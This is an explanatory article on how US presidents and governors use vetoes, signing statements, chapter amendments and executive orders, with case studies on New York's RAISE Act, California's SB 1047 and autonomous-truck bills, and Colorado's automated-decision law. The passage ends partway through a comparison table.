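# Vetoes, Signing Statements and Executive Orders in AI Safety Policy

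## What a governor or president can do with a passed bill

On December 19, 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which requires companies that build the most capable AI models to publish safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The legislature had passed the bill in June. Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and the maximum fine for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, as Berman and Oberfield (2025) reported in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*.

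In the United States, a bill passed by Congress goes to the president before it can become law, and a bill passed by a state legislature goes to the governor. Since 2023, these officials have decided at this stage what many American AI safety rules would contain and whether some would exist at all. Most of the disputes over these rules concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which statutes often define by the computing power used to train them.

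### The veto and the clock

The states follow the federal procedure in Article I, Section 7 of the Constitution, with variations. The president has ten days after a bill arrives, not counting Sundays, to decide what to do with it. A signature makes the bill law. To veto it, the president returns it to the chamber where it began, with written objections known as a veto message. Congress can then override the veto and make the bill law if two thirds of the members voting in each chamber support it. Neither chamber has to hold an override vote, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* (2019). Leaders who expect to lose often don't try.

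If the president takes no action on a bill and Congress is in session when the ten days run out, the bill becomes law without a signature. This lets a president accept a bill without endorsing it. If Congress has adjourned and the president cannot return the bill, it does not become law. Congress cannot override this, which is called a pocket veto, so supporters have to introduce a new bill and pass it through both chambers again. The Congressional Research Service counted 1,066 pocket vetoes among the 2,576 presidential vetoes between 1789 and July 2019.

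Every governor has a veto too. California's governor ordinarily has 12 days to act on a bill, but gets longer for the many bills that arrive as the legislature finishes its work. For those, Article IV, Section 10, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, gives the governor until September 30 in even-numbered years and 30 days from the start of the legislature's recess in odd-numbered years. Governor Gavin Newsom used nearly all of that time in 2024, vetoing the frontier AI bill SB 1047 on September 29. California has no pocket veto, because a bill always becomes law if the governor takes no action on it.

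New York has something like a pocket veto. While the legislature is in session, a bill becomes law if the governor does not act on it within ten days, not counting Sundays. After the final adjournment, no bill becomes law unless the governor approves it within 30 days, according to the constitutional text that the New York State Senate publishes. The clock starts when the bill reaches the governor, which can be long after it passed. The RAISE Act cleared both chambers on June 12, 2025, but did not reach Governor Hochul until December.

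Virginia's governor has the shortest deadline of the five executives compared here. Under Article V, Section 6 in Virginia LIS's *Constitution of Virginia*, the governor has seven days to act on a bill during a session, and the bill becomes law if the governor does nothing. Colorado's constitution allows ten days, or 30 once the legislature has adjourned, and a bill also becomes law if the governor doesn't act in that time.

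| Executive | Days to decide | Votes needed to override | How often overrides succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 10, Sundays excepted | Two thirds of members voting in each chamber | 111 of 2,576 vetoes from 1789 to July 2019, and one more in January 2021 |
| California | 12; at the end of a session, 30 days or until September 30 | Two thirds of each chamber's full membership | Last override of a bill in July 1979, of a budget item in February 1980 |
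| New York | 10, Sundays excepted; 30 after final adjournment | Two thirds of the members elected to each chamber | Rare |
| Colorado | 10; 30 after adjournment | Two thirds of the members elected to each chamber | Rare |
| Virginia | 7; 30 after adjournment | Two thirds of members present in each chamber, including a majority of those elected | Rare |

States commonly require a two-thirds vote to override a veto, but North Carolina, Maryland and Illinois require three fifths, and a handful of states require only a simple majority (Henderson 2026, *What Is a Veto Override and How Does It Work in Congress*).

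The 4.3% federal success rate makes overrides look slightly harder than they are. Before 1961, most vetoes were of private bills, which benefited a named person or company, and Congress seldom contested those vetoes. Excluding private bills and pocket vetoes, the Congressional Research Service found that Congress overrode 38 of 245 vetoes from 1961 to 2019, or 15.5%. Even so, an override needs many votes from the president's own party unless the other party holds a very large majority. The only override of Donald Trump's first term saved the annual defense bill, which many members of both parties had already supported.

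California's legislature last overrode a veto in February 1980, when it restored a budget item, according to *Data on California Veto Overrides* (Micheli, 2024). It had also overridden Governor Jerry Brown twice within 11 days in July 1979, once over back pay for state employees and once over sales of insurance by bank holding companies. Governors issued 8,710 vetoes over the next four decades without being overridden, according to a count by state Senate researchers published in the Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* (2021).

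CalMatters (2024) reported that about 90% of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed with more than two thirds of legislators in favor, enough to override a veto. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at the University of California, Berkeley, said legislators are reluctant to override because of party loyalty and self-protection. The second motive is easy to understand, since a legislator who defies the governor over one bill will need a signature on the next. Legislators also have limited time to act. Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* cites a joint rule that gives the two chambers 60 calendar days, not counting joint recesses, to take up a veto. So a lopsided vote for a California bill is poor evidence that it would survive a veto.

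### Getting part of a bill

A president or governor who objects to one clause of a bill usually cannot strike it. The exception is the item veto, which applies to spending. Congress gave presidents this power in 1996, and Bill Clinton used it to remove several Pentagon programs from the 1998 budget. Congress restored some of them over a further veto, as Brookings (2024) records, and the Supreme Court ruled the power unconstitutional in 1998. Many governors still have an item veto, and California's governor can use it to reduce an appropriation as well as delete it. But an AI safety bill consists mostly of duties and penalties, which the item veto does not cover.

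Virginia's governor may sign a bill, veto it, or return it with recommended amendments. The General Assembly reconvenes on the sixth Wednesday after it adjourns, for up to three days unless it votes to extend. According to Virginia LIS, it may then consider only the bills that the governor has returned with amendments or objections. If both chambers accept the amendments by majority vote, the amended bill becomes law. If they reject the amendments and cannot pass the original text by a two-thirds vote, the bill goes back to the governor, who has 30 days to act on it. Legislators who reject the governor's amendments therefore risk losing the bill, because they cannot override a veto at that point, under the provision reproduced in FindLaw's *Virginia Constitution of 1971 Art. V, § 6*.

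New York's constitution has no such procedure, but its governors have created an informal one that relies on the threat of a veto. Before the governor acts on a bill, the governor's staff negotiate changes with its sponsors and the legislative leaders. The governor then signs the bill exactly as it passed. The legislature passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that rewrites the law just signed, and the governor signs that too. (A "chapter" is New York's term for an act in the year's numbered series.) Berman and Oberfield describe the bargain as an agreement to sign the bill only if lawmakers immediately revise it as the governor has asked.

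The governor records the terms in an approval memorandum. In hers for the RAISE Act, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature on changes. The legislature has no legal obligation to pass the second bill containing the agreed changes, and the original version remains law until it does. The arrangement holds because the same people will be bargaining over hundreds of other bills, and a legislature that broke its word would have more trouble getting later bills signed.

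Much of the veto's influence comes before a bill reaches the governor or president, since sponsors who expect a veto trim their bills. Presidents make veto threats formally in Statements of Administration Policy, which the White House typically sends to Congress shortly before a floor debate.

### What a signing statement is worth

An executive can also sign a bill while objecting to it in a signing statement. When Trump approved the annual defense act on December 18, 2025, the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) listed 25 sections that would require the president to give Congress privileged information. Trump wrote that the administration would treat them as "consistent with the President's constitutional authority to withhold information". California calls this kind of document a signing message, and in New York the approval memorandum serves the same purpose.

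A signing statement does not change the law. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *Presidential Signing Statements*, a report updated in 2012, that there is little support for the idea that these statements have legal force of their own. They affect practice through the officials who have to carry out the law and who work for the person who signed it.

Walter Dellinger, then head of the Justice Department office that advises the president on law, wrote the standard defense of signing statements in *The Legal Significance of Presidential Signing Statements* (1993). He thought it uncontroversial for a president to explain a law to the public or to tell agencies how to interpret it, and such instructions bind agencies within the limits of the statute. He also defended a harder case, in which a president signs a law while announcing that part of it is unconstitutional and will not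 be enforced. He reasoned that if the Constitution permits a president to disregard a clearly unconstitutional provision, at least one that invades presidential powers, the president may presumably say so when signing. There is some historical support for this. Thomas Jefferson had advised George Washington in 1791 that the veto was the protection against such laws, but as president in 1803 he signed the funding for the Louisiana Purchase while believing the purchase unconstitutional.

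Signing statements became a national controversy in 2006, after the *Boston Globe* reported that George W. Bush had claimed authority to disobey more than 750 laws. An American Bar Association task force responded with a *Recommendation* that opposed any signing statement that claims a right to disregard a law the president has just signed, or that reads the law against the clear intent of Congress. The task force argued that a president with constitutional doubts should raise them while the bill is pending and veto the bill if they remain, because the Constitution requires the president to approve or reject the whole bill.

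The task force had identified a real difficulty, because Congress can override a veto but gets no vote on a refusal to enforce. Dellinger had conceded in a footnote that such a refusal has "substantially the effect of a line-item veto". The association's final resolution nonetheless condemned only the "misuse" of signing statements, as Cass and Strauss noted in *The ABA and the Presidential Signing Statements Controversy*.

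In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel replied that Bush's signing statements were indistinguishable from those of earlier presidents. That was largely right about their content, and the Congressional Research Service had reached a similar view. But Bush objected far more often, in 79% of his 161 signing statements, compared with 34% of 250 for Ronald Reagan and 18% of 381 for Clinton. He challenged more than 1,000 separate provisions.

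Judges have mostly ignored signing statements. In *Presidential Signing Statements Accompanying the Fiscal Year 2006 Appropriations Acts* (2007), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, reported finding fewer than 140 federal cases since 1945 that cited one. Courts usually used the statements to supplement sources such as committee reports, and rarely treated them as authoritative. When Richard Nixon signed a 1971 military bill, he declared that its policy on withdrawing from Indochina had no binding force. A federal district court rejected that position in *DaCosta v. Nixon*, holding that no executive statement "denying efficacy to legislation could have either validity or effect".

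One exception is *United States v. Story* (1989), in which a federal appeals court gave weight to Reagan's reading of a statute because the executive branch had helped negotiate the compromise behind it. By that reasoning, a governor who had negotiated a bill's wording would be a better guide to its meaning than one who signed reluctantly and complained, though state courts make their own rules on this.

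It is harder to establish whether agencies follow the law or the president's objection. The GAO examined 19 of the 160 provisions that Bush had objected to in one year's spending acts. Agencies had carried out ten as written but not six others, and the remaining three were never triggered. The failures were mostly small. For instance, the border agency did not move its checkpoints near Tucson every seven days as Congress had directed. The GAO declined to attribute any of the six failures to the signing statements.

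In 1984, Reagan signed a law on government contracting but objected to a provision that froze contract awards during certain investigations. The White House budget office then told agencies not to cooperate. A court upheld the provision in March 1985, but the administration gave way only after further rulings and a House committee vote to cut off money for the Attorney General's office. A governor who signs an AI law with objections is in a weaker position than Reagan was, because most of the law's duties fall on companies. They have to comply whatever the signing message says, unless the legislature changes the text. The governor can, however, influence how hard state agencies enforce the law.

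### What an executive order can do without a bill

An executive order is a written directive to the government's own agencies that doesn't require a vote by the legislature. A president can use one to commission studies of AI risks, have agencies draft technical guidance, or tell the Justice Department which lawsuits to prepare. Orders can also set conditions for the AI systems the government buys, but these apply only to private companies that choose to sell to the government.

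An executive order cannot create duties for a private company unless a statute already gives the executive the power to impose them. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Harry Truman had ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court found no authority for it in any statute or in the Constitution. The majority wrote, in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, that a president's part in lawmaking is limited to recommending laws and vetoing them. This is why Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 when it required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Governors face the same kind of limit under their own constitutions.

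A president cannot preempt state AI rules, meaning displace them with federal law, by executive order alone. Congress can do so by passing a statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power. So in his order of December 11, 2025, Trump warned states that they risked a federal lawsuit if they regulated AI. Berman and Oberfield considered it an open question whether such suits could succeed. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

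Executive orders are easy to undo, because a successor can revoke one with a signature. Trump issued 220 in his first term, and by January 2025 presidents had revoked 72 of them. Repealing a statute takes another bill, which has to pass both chambers and then go to the executive for approval.

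## Technology bills on the executive's desk before AI laws, 1995 to 2023

Presidents and governors used these powers on technology bills well before any legislature passed an AI safety law, with very different results. Congress overrode two presidential vetoes, one issued in 1995 and one in 2020, enacting both bills unchanged. Governor Newsom of California vetoed a licensing bill for cryptocurrency companies in 2022 and signed its successor a year later. He also twice vetoed a requirement for human drivers in autonomous trucks, which never became law. In New York, Governor Hochul signed a law on repairing electronics in December 2022 only after legislators accepted changes that a technology trade group had drafted.

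### Two vetoes that Congress overrode

In the early 1990s, shareholders often sued technology companies after their share prices fell sharply, claiming that executives had misled them about the company's prospects. Tech Monitor listed Hewlett-Packard, Apple, Sun Microsystems and Intel among the companies that had faced what it called frivolous suits. The industry wanted Congress to make such cases harder to bring, and the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 did so. Anyone who wanted to represent other shareholders in a class action had to swear that they had not bought the shares on a lawyer's instructions. Plaintiffs had to meet a stricter standard to allege that a company had intended to deceive. A "safe harbor" protected companies that published forecasts if they included meaningful warnings about what could go wrong.

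Lawyers for shareholders opposed the bill, and other critics argued that it stripped protection from ordinary investors. President Bill Clinton vetoed it on December 19, 1995, though he accepted most of it. In *Message to the House of Representatives*, Clinton (1995) wrote that he had been willing to sign the Senate's version with a suitable safe harbor. He objected to changes that negotiators from the two chambers had made while merging their bills. He would accept the pleading rule of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York, which was already the strictest in the country. The negotiators had deleted a Senate amendment adopting that court's case law and had stated on the record that they intended a stricter rule.

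Clinton accepted the wording of the safe harbor but not the negotiators' explanatory statement, which he expected judges to consult and thought weakened the required warnings. He also thought the penalties for baseless filings fell harder on plaintiffs than on defendants. He listed a correction for each point and promised to sign a revised bill as soon as it reached him.

Congress did not need to accept the offer. The House overrode the veto the next day by 319 to 100, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > House > Vote 852*. It had approved the final text by 320 to 102 earlier that month, so the veto changed hardly any votes there. The Senate followed on December 22 by 68 to 30, according to Voteview, two votes more than the required two-thirds. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so at least 15 Democrats voted against their own president. The act became law with all three features Clinton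 had asked Congress to remove. A veto that asks for a few modest corrections can be effective when sponsors are unsure of their votes, but these sponsors already had a bipartisan coalition.

In December 2020, President Trump tried to use a veto to make Congress repeal Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. The annual defense authorization act, which sets military policy and approves spending programs, was about to pass without a repeal. Trump wrote on Twitter that he would be forced to "unequivocally VETO" it unless it ended Section 230, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens to Veto Defense Bill Without Tech Shield Changes* reported. His administration had also pressed congressional leaders to add language limiting how far companies could moderate content. The technology industry did not have to do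 much to oppose the repeal. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump Vetoes Key Defense Bill Calling It Gift to China* reported that even Trump's allies thought a defense bill was the wrong place for it.

Trump vetoed the bill on December 23, as he had threatened. In his veto message, printed in the Congressional Record (2020), he argued that Section 230 helped foreign disinformation spread and so endangered national security and elections. He also objected to renaming military bases, limits on withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, Germany and South Korea, a cap on emergency construction money, and an amendment that he said would slow the rollout of 5G networks. He had publicized his Section 230 demand most, but he might have vetoed the bill over the bases alone, since he had threatened that too.

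The House overrode Trump's veto on December 28 by 322 to 87. ProPublica's *House Vote 253* shows 109 Republicans voting for the override and 66 against. Before the vote, Mac Thornberry, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told the House that "not a comma has changed", according to Defense One's *House votes to override Trump's NDAA veto* (2021). The Senate voted 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021, according to Axios' *Congress overrides Trump's veto of defense spending bill* (2021). The Senate Press Gallery's *Friday, January 1, 2021* (2021) lists Bernie Sanders and five Democrats among the 13. They were probably not voting to defend Trump's position.

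The final law kept the plan to rename the bases and did not change Section 230. Trump presumably chose to veto this bill because Congress passes it every year and legislators would hate to lose it. That also gave them a strong reason to override him.

### Cryptocurrency licensing: vetoed in 2022, signed in 2023

California's legislature passed AB 2269 at the end of August 2022. The bill would have required cryptocurrency exchanges and other digital asset companies to hold a state license from January 1, 2025 (Jones Day, *California Moves to Regulate Digital Asset Exchanges and Cryptocurrency Companies*, 2022). It would also have restricted trading in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of something else, such as the dollar. The Consumer Federation of California supported the bill, and the Blockchain Association, an industry group, opposed it. The Assembly vote was 71 to 0, according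 to dot.LA, and people had expected Governor Newsom to sign the bill, according to Jones Day.

Governor Newsom vetoed the digital asset licensing bill on September 23, 2022. Newsom (2022) said he shared the author's aim of protecting Californians from financial harm but thought it "premature to lock a licensing structure in statute". His administration was still studying how the state should regulate digital assets, under an executive order he had issued in May, and the federal government was preparing its own rules. He also objected that the new program would need a loan of tens of millions of dollars from the state's general fund in its first years, which he wanted handled in the annual budget process.

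The executive order could not license anyone by itself, but the research begun under it gave Newsom grounds to call the legislature's bill premature.

Assemblymember Tim Grayson, the bill's author, followed it with AB 39, which Newsom signed on October 13, 2023. The new bill kept the main parts of the vetoed one, including a state license issued by the same department and limits on stablecoins. It delayed the start date to July 2025, and legislators later postponed it again, to July 2026. In his signing message, Newsom said that some of the law's terms were ambiguous and would need more work, both in regulations and in statute.

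When Newsom signed, Congress had still not passed a general law on digital assets, one of the things he had wanted to wait for. It is hard to say how much his objections in 2022 were about timing and how much they were about having his own department shape the rules first. The policy still became law, but the veto delayed it by about 13 months and, together with the later postponement, put off the licensing requirement by 18 months.

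### Human drivers in autonomous trucks: vetoed twice

AB 316, which California's legislature passed in September 2023, would have required a human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles already prohibited driverless trucks of that size, and the bill was meant to stop the department from lifting that prohibition on its own.

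The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, sponsored the bill, and highway safety advocates backed it. Driverless technology companies, Silicon Valley lobbyists and chambers of commerce opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The bill still had wide support in the legislature, with votes of 69 to 4 in the Assembly and 36 to 2 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*.

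Newsom vetoed the bill on September 22, 2023, calling it unnecessary in *AB 316 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2023). He argued that the legislature had given the DMV authority over autonomous vehicles in 2012, and that the department consulted experts, could suspend permits and was already preparing new rules. To address the union's worry about jobs, he told the state's labor agency to hold discussions the following year on how driverless trucks might affect employment.

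Newsom also described the bill as a ban on driverless testing and operation. Its author, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, objected in her office's *Assembly Speaker pro Tempore Issues Statement on Veto of AB 316* (2023), saying the bill let companies test and deploy the trucks as long as a person was on board. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The bill would have allowed trucks with a safety operator, but companies could not have sold a service that saved the cost of a driver.

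AB 316 passed both chambers with far more than two thirds of the vote, but the Assembly let the March 2024 override deadline expire without a vote. Aguiar-Curry instead introduced a nearly identical bill, AB 2286. According to CARB's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024), the new bill again required a human operator and directed the DMV to report on safety and jobs by 2030 or five years after testing began, whichever came later.

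Newsom vetoed that bill on September 27, 2024, two days before he vetoed SB 1047. This time he relied more on competition with other states. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) counted 35 jurisdictions that had authorized testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and said California was the only state that actively prohibited them. By then the DMV had also published draft rules, which he could offer as an alternative to the bill. The rules would limit the trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more and bar them from carrying hazardous materials. He added that his office had offered "multiple rounds of suggested amendments", which the bill's supporters had not accepted. He didn't say what the amendments were, so it is difficult to judge whether they were a reasonable compromise or would have made the bill ineffective.

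In 2025 Aguiar-Curry tried a narrower bill on autonomous delivery vehicles. It passed the Assembly, but a senator had it moved to the inactive file in September, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33*.

On April 28, 2026, two years and seven months after the first veto, the DMV finished rules that removed the prohibition on heavy autonomous vehicles. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test heavy vehicles for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to operate commercially. It must also submit a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe.

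Newsom's vetoes blocked the legislature's plan to require a person in every self-driving truck until lawmakers decided otherwise. The DMV's rules require a safety driver only for the first stage of testing. The vetoes also left the decision with the DMV, which answers to the governor and can change its rules again without a legislative vote.

### The repair law that New York rewrote after passing it

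New York's Digital Fair Repair Act required manufacturers to supply owners and independent repair shops with the parts, tools and manuals they needed to fix electronic devices. Companies such as Apple had often limited these to authorized repairers. To get the bill through, its sponsors had already agreed to exclude home appliances, farm equipment, medical devices and police radios. It passed the Senate 59 to 4 and the Assembly 147 to 2 in early June 2022, according to LegiScan's *Votes*.

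Manufacturers had not expected the repair bill to pass. The Markup's *How Big Tech Rewrote the Nation's First Cellphone Repair Law* (2023), an investigation published with Grist, used letters, emails and drafts to trace how they then lobbied Governor Hochul. In July and August, Apple, IBM and TechNet, a trade association whose members include Apple, Google and Samsung, asked her to veto the bill. When she did not, TechNet sent her office a copy with its edits marked. Microsoft also asked for changes, but not for a veto.

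Hochul's staff sent TechNet's draft to repair advocates for comment. The advocates passed it to the office of the bill's Assembly sponsor, Patricia Fahy, which passed it to the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency. One member of the commission's staff warned that manufacturers could easily abuse a clause letting them sell assemblies of parts instead of single components. Another of TechNet's edits deleted the duty to help repairers reset security locks, which the staff thought could leave a "hollow right to repair". The final law included both edits and many others, some of them word for word.

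Hochul signed the original bill on December 28, 2022, after legislators agreed to revise it through a chapter amendment. She wrote in her approval memorandum that the bill as drafted had "technical issues that could put safety and security at risk", as Engadget's *New York’s governor signs watered-down right-to-repair bill* reported, and that some repairs could injure people. Readers can compare the two versions clause by clause in the text published by the New York State Senate.

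| Subject | Bill passed in June 2022 | Law after the chapter amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Devices covered | Most products worth over $10 that depend on digital electronics | Only products first made, and first sold or used in New York, from July 1, 2023 |
| Business and government contracts | Covered | Excluded, unless retailers also sell the product directly |
| Terms for parts | Equivalent to the best terms an authorized repairer gets | "Reasonable" costs and terms |
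| Security locks | Manufacturers must supply what repairers need to reset them | No such duty |
| Assemblies | No specific permission to replace single components with assemblies | Allowed where badly installed components may pose a heightened safety risk |
| Manuals | Free, apart from printing and postage | The same, for manuals required for repair |
| Penalty | Up to $500 per violation | The same |

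The amendment also exempted electric bicycles, alarm systems and commercial electrical equipment. Independent shops now had to tell customers in writing that they were not authorized repairers and that a repair might affect the warranty.

The matching text is good evidence of where the changes came from, though Hochul may have believed the safety argument. Some of it is plausible, since a badly fitted battery can catch fire. But safety doesn't explain why the law should exclude laptops that a school buys in bulk under contract, or every phone already on sale. The Federal Trade Commission also examined manufacturers' cybersecurity case for restricting repairs in 2021 and found "scant evidence" for it.

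Opinions differed on how much of the law was left. Louis Rossmann, a repair technician with a large YouTube following, called it "functionally useless", while the head of Consumer Reports congratulated Hochul on a landmark law, according to Government Technology's *New York Law Mandating High-Tech Repair Options Signed*. Gay Gordon-Byrne, who had lobbied for such laws for years, thought it a good start that other states could improve on. That judgment seems the fairest of the three, because owners of newly made phones gained a right to parts and manuals, but the law did nothing for devices people already owned.

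The legislature accepted these terms even though it had passed the bill by margins large enough to override a veto. Hochul had leverage because the legislature's two-year term ended three days after she signed. If she had refused, the sponsors would have had to start again in January with a new bill. Nathan Proctor of the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, compared the process to getting a bill through "a third chamber of the Legislature". In early 2023, the Assembly passed the chapter amendment by 143 to 0 and the Senate by 60 to 1, according to LegiScan's *NY A01285*. Hochul signed it on March 3, and she used the same procedure on the RAISE Act in 2025.

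## Automated-decision laws: Colorado signs with objections, Virginia vetoes, 2024 to 2026

On May 17, 2024, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed SB 24-205, the first broad state law on the use of AI in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions. In his signing letter, he asked legislators to change the law before it took effect. It never took effect, because the legislature delayed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027. Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont stopped two bills by threatening to veto them, then signed a third that he had helped write.

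The Colorado and Virginia bills, and Connecticut's early ones, dealt with what their sponsors called algorithmic discrimination. For example, a system that ranks job applicants might learn from a company's past hiring to score one group lower, even though nobody intended it to.

### What Colorado's law required

SB 24-205 applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made a "consequential decision" about a person or was a substantial factor in one. These were decisions about education, jobs, finance, government services, healthcare, housing, insurance and legal services. The law set separate duties for developers, which make the systems, and deployers, which use them, such as employers, banks and landlords.

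Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. According to the official abstract in Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer was presumed to have used reasonable care if it followed specified provisions, such as giving deployers certain information about the system, but the state could rebut that presumption with evidence. Developers also had to publish a summary of how they managed these risks and tell the attorney general about any significant ones they discovered.

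The law required more of deployers. They had to have a risk-management policy, review each system yearly, tell people when AI was making a consequential decision about them, and offer them an appeal, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. Each violation carried a penalty of $20,000, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the AI company xAI later filed to challenge the law.

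Some consumer advocates thought this was too little. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that enforcement was very weak and that the exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets were too broad. He still thought it was about the best result available, because the bill had grown out of a model text drafted by Workday, a company that sells HR software. Workday said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the bill's sponsor, had modeled his bill on Connecticut's.

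### Polis signs "with reservations"

Polis had founded technology companies before he entered politics, and his administration had urged Rodriguez to set up a task force instead of passing the bill. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill might not have enough guardrails. The bill passed the Senate by 28 to 7 and the House by 41 to 22, according to LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The House total was three votes short of the two thirds of its 65 members needed for an override, so a veto would probably have stood.

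Some people at the Capitol expected Polis to veto the bill, but he had told reporters earlier in May that he was comfortable with it because it would not take effect until February 1, 2026, which left "ample time for any improvements".

In his signing letter, Polis listed what he thought needed improving. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organization, summarized the objections in *The Lurking Dangers in State-Level AI Regulation* (Rinehart, 2024). Polis thought the law created a complex compliance regime for every developer and deployer in the state. Companies would have to explain to consumers how AI had contributed to a decision, what data it had used and where the data came from. They would also have to let people correct that data and appeal the result, which could mean paying staff to review decisions.

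He also objected that the law regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent, which he presented as a departure from the usual approach to discrimination. It was less of a departure than he suggested. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that federal employment law can prohibit hiring tests that exclude a protected group without good reason, even if the employer meant no harm. The Colorado law's novelty was that companies would have to look for such effects in advance and report them.

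Polis's last objection was to each state regulating AI separately. He warned that a "patchwork across the country" could hold back innovation and competition, and argued that the federal government was better placed to protect consumers. If Congress did not override state laws with a national one, he wanted Colorado's legislature to amend its own law in line with evidence-based recommendations. He urged legislators "to significantly improve on this before it takes effect". He later supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, as the Reason Foundation, a libertarian research organization, pointed out.

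According to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), Polis wanted companies and others to "fine tune" the law before its start date. His objections went further than that, because a law without advance disclosure, consumer appeals or liability for unintended results would have kept little of Rodriguez's bill.

The letter had no legal force, but within four weeks the sponsor had agreed to change the law. On June 13, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser published a joint statement promising to "revise the new law". They planned to narrow its definition of AI, put more of the burden on developers than on small companies using someone else's software, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. They also said they would consider postponing the start date.

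### Two attempts to amend the law in 2025

Rodriguez introduced an amending bill, SB 25-318, late in the 2025 session. It addressed some of Polis's concerns by clarifying definitions and exempting small businesses from some rules, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. But business groups complained that the bill would not make compliance easier and would make parts of it harder. Consumer groups also lobbied over the text. On May 5, the Senate's business committee ended the bill by postponing it indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025).

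The bill's failure seemed to surprise Polis, who told The Colorado Sun (2025) that afternoon that he had no update on it yet. Later that day he sent legislators a letter asking them to delay the law until January 2027. Weiser, the mayor of Denver, a US senator and two US representatives, all Democrats, also signed it. The next night, Representative William Lindstedt tried to add a delay through a House amendment, which set off 90 minutes of maneuvering, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations*. The attempt failed, and the February 2026 start date remained.

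Governors can usually call special sessions of the legislature, and Polis called one by executive order on August 6, 2025, partly to deal with the AI law. He argued that the law would impose high costs on state and local governments and on businesses. Weiser, who would have to enforce it, had called the law "really problematic" that month.

Rodriguez again failed to find terms that all sides would accept, so he reduced his bill to a change of date. "It became impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone," he told the Senate, as The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Polis signed the bill on August 28. It moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025), and changed none of the duties Polis had objected to 15 months earlier.

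### The federal lawsuit and the replacement law

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Weiser in federal court to block the law. The company, which makes the Grok models, argued that the law would compel it to express the state's views, in violation of the First Amendment. It focused on the definition of algorithmic discrimination, which exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that the state was therefore prohibiting only the discrimination it disliked. The company also argued that the law was vague and regulated business outside Colorado.

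xAI used Polis's signing letter as evidence. Near the start of its complaint it quoted his "reservations" and his warning about a patchwork, then the joint statement of June 2024 and the letter of May 2025. It concluded that Polis and Weiser had "publicly (and repeatedly)" acknowledged that the law was fundamentally flawed. This was useful for publicity but weak as a legal argument, since a governor can dislike a perfectly constitutional law. Polis's main complaints were about cost and competition, and had little to do with free speech.

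The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, four months after President Trump issued an order threatening to sue states that regulated AI. The government argued that companies would have to adjust their systems by race or sex to avoid liability for unequal results. The same day, all three parties asked the court to suspend enforcement. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27.

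His order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars the attorney general from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any replacement law passed in the 2026 session. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to make its request.

The legislature then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Polis signed on May 14. Rodriguez was again a sponsor. The rewrite omitted the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). In *A view from DC* (2026), Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explained how the new law works.

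| Subject | SB 24-205, signed in 2024 | SB 26-189, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision |
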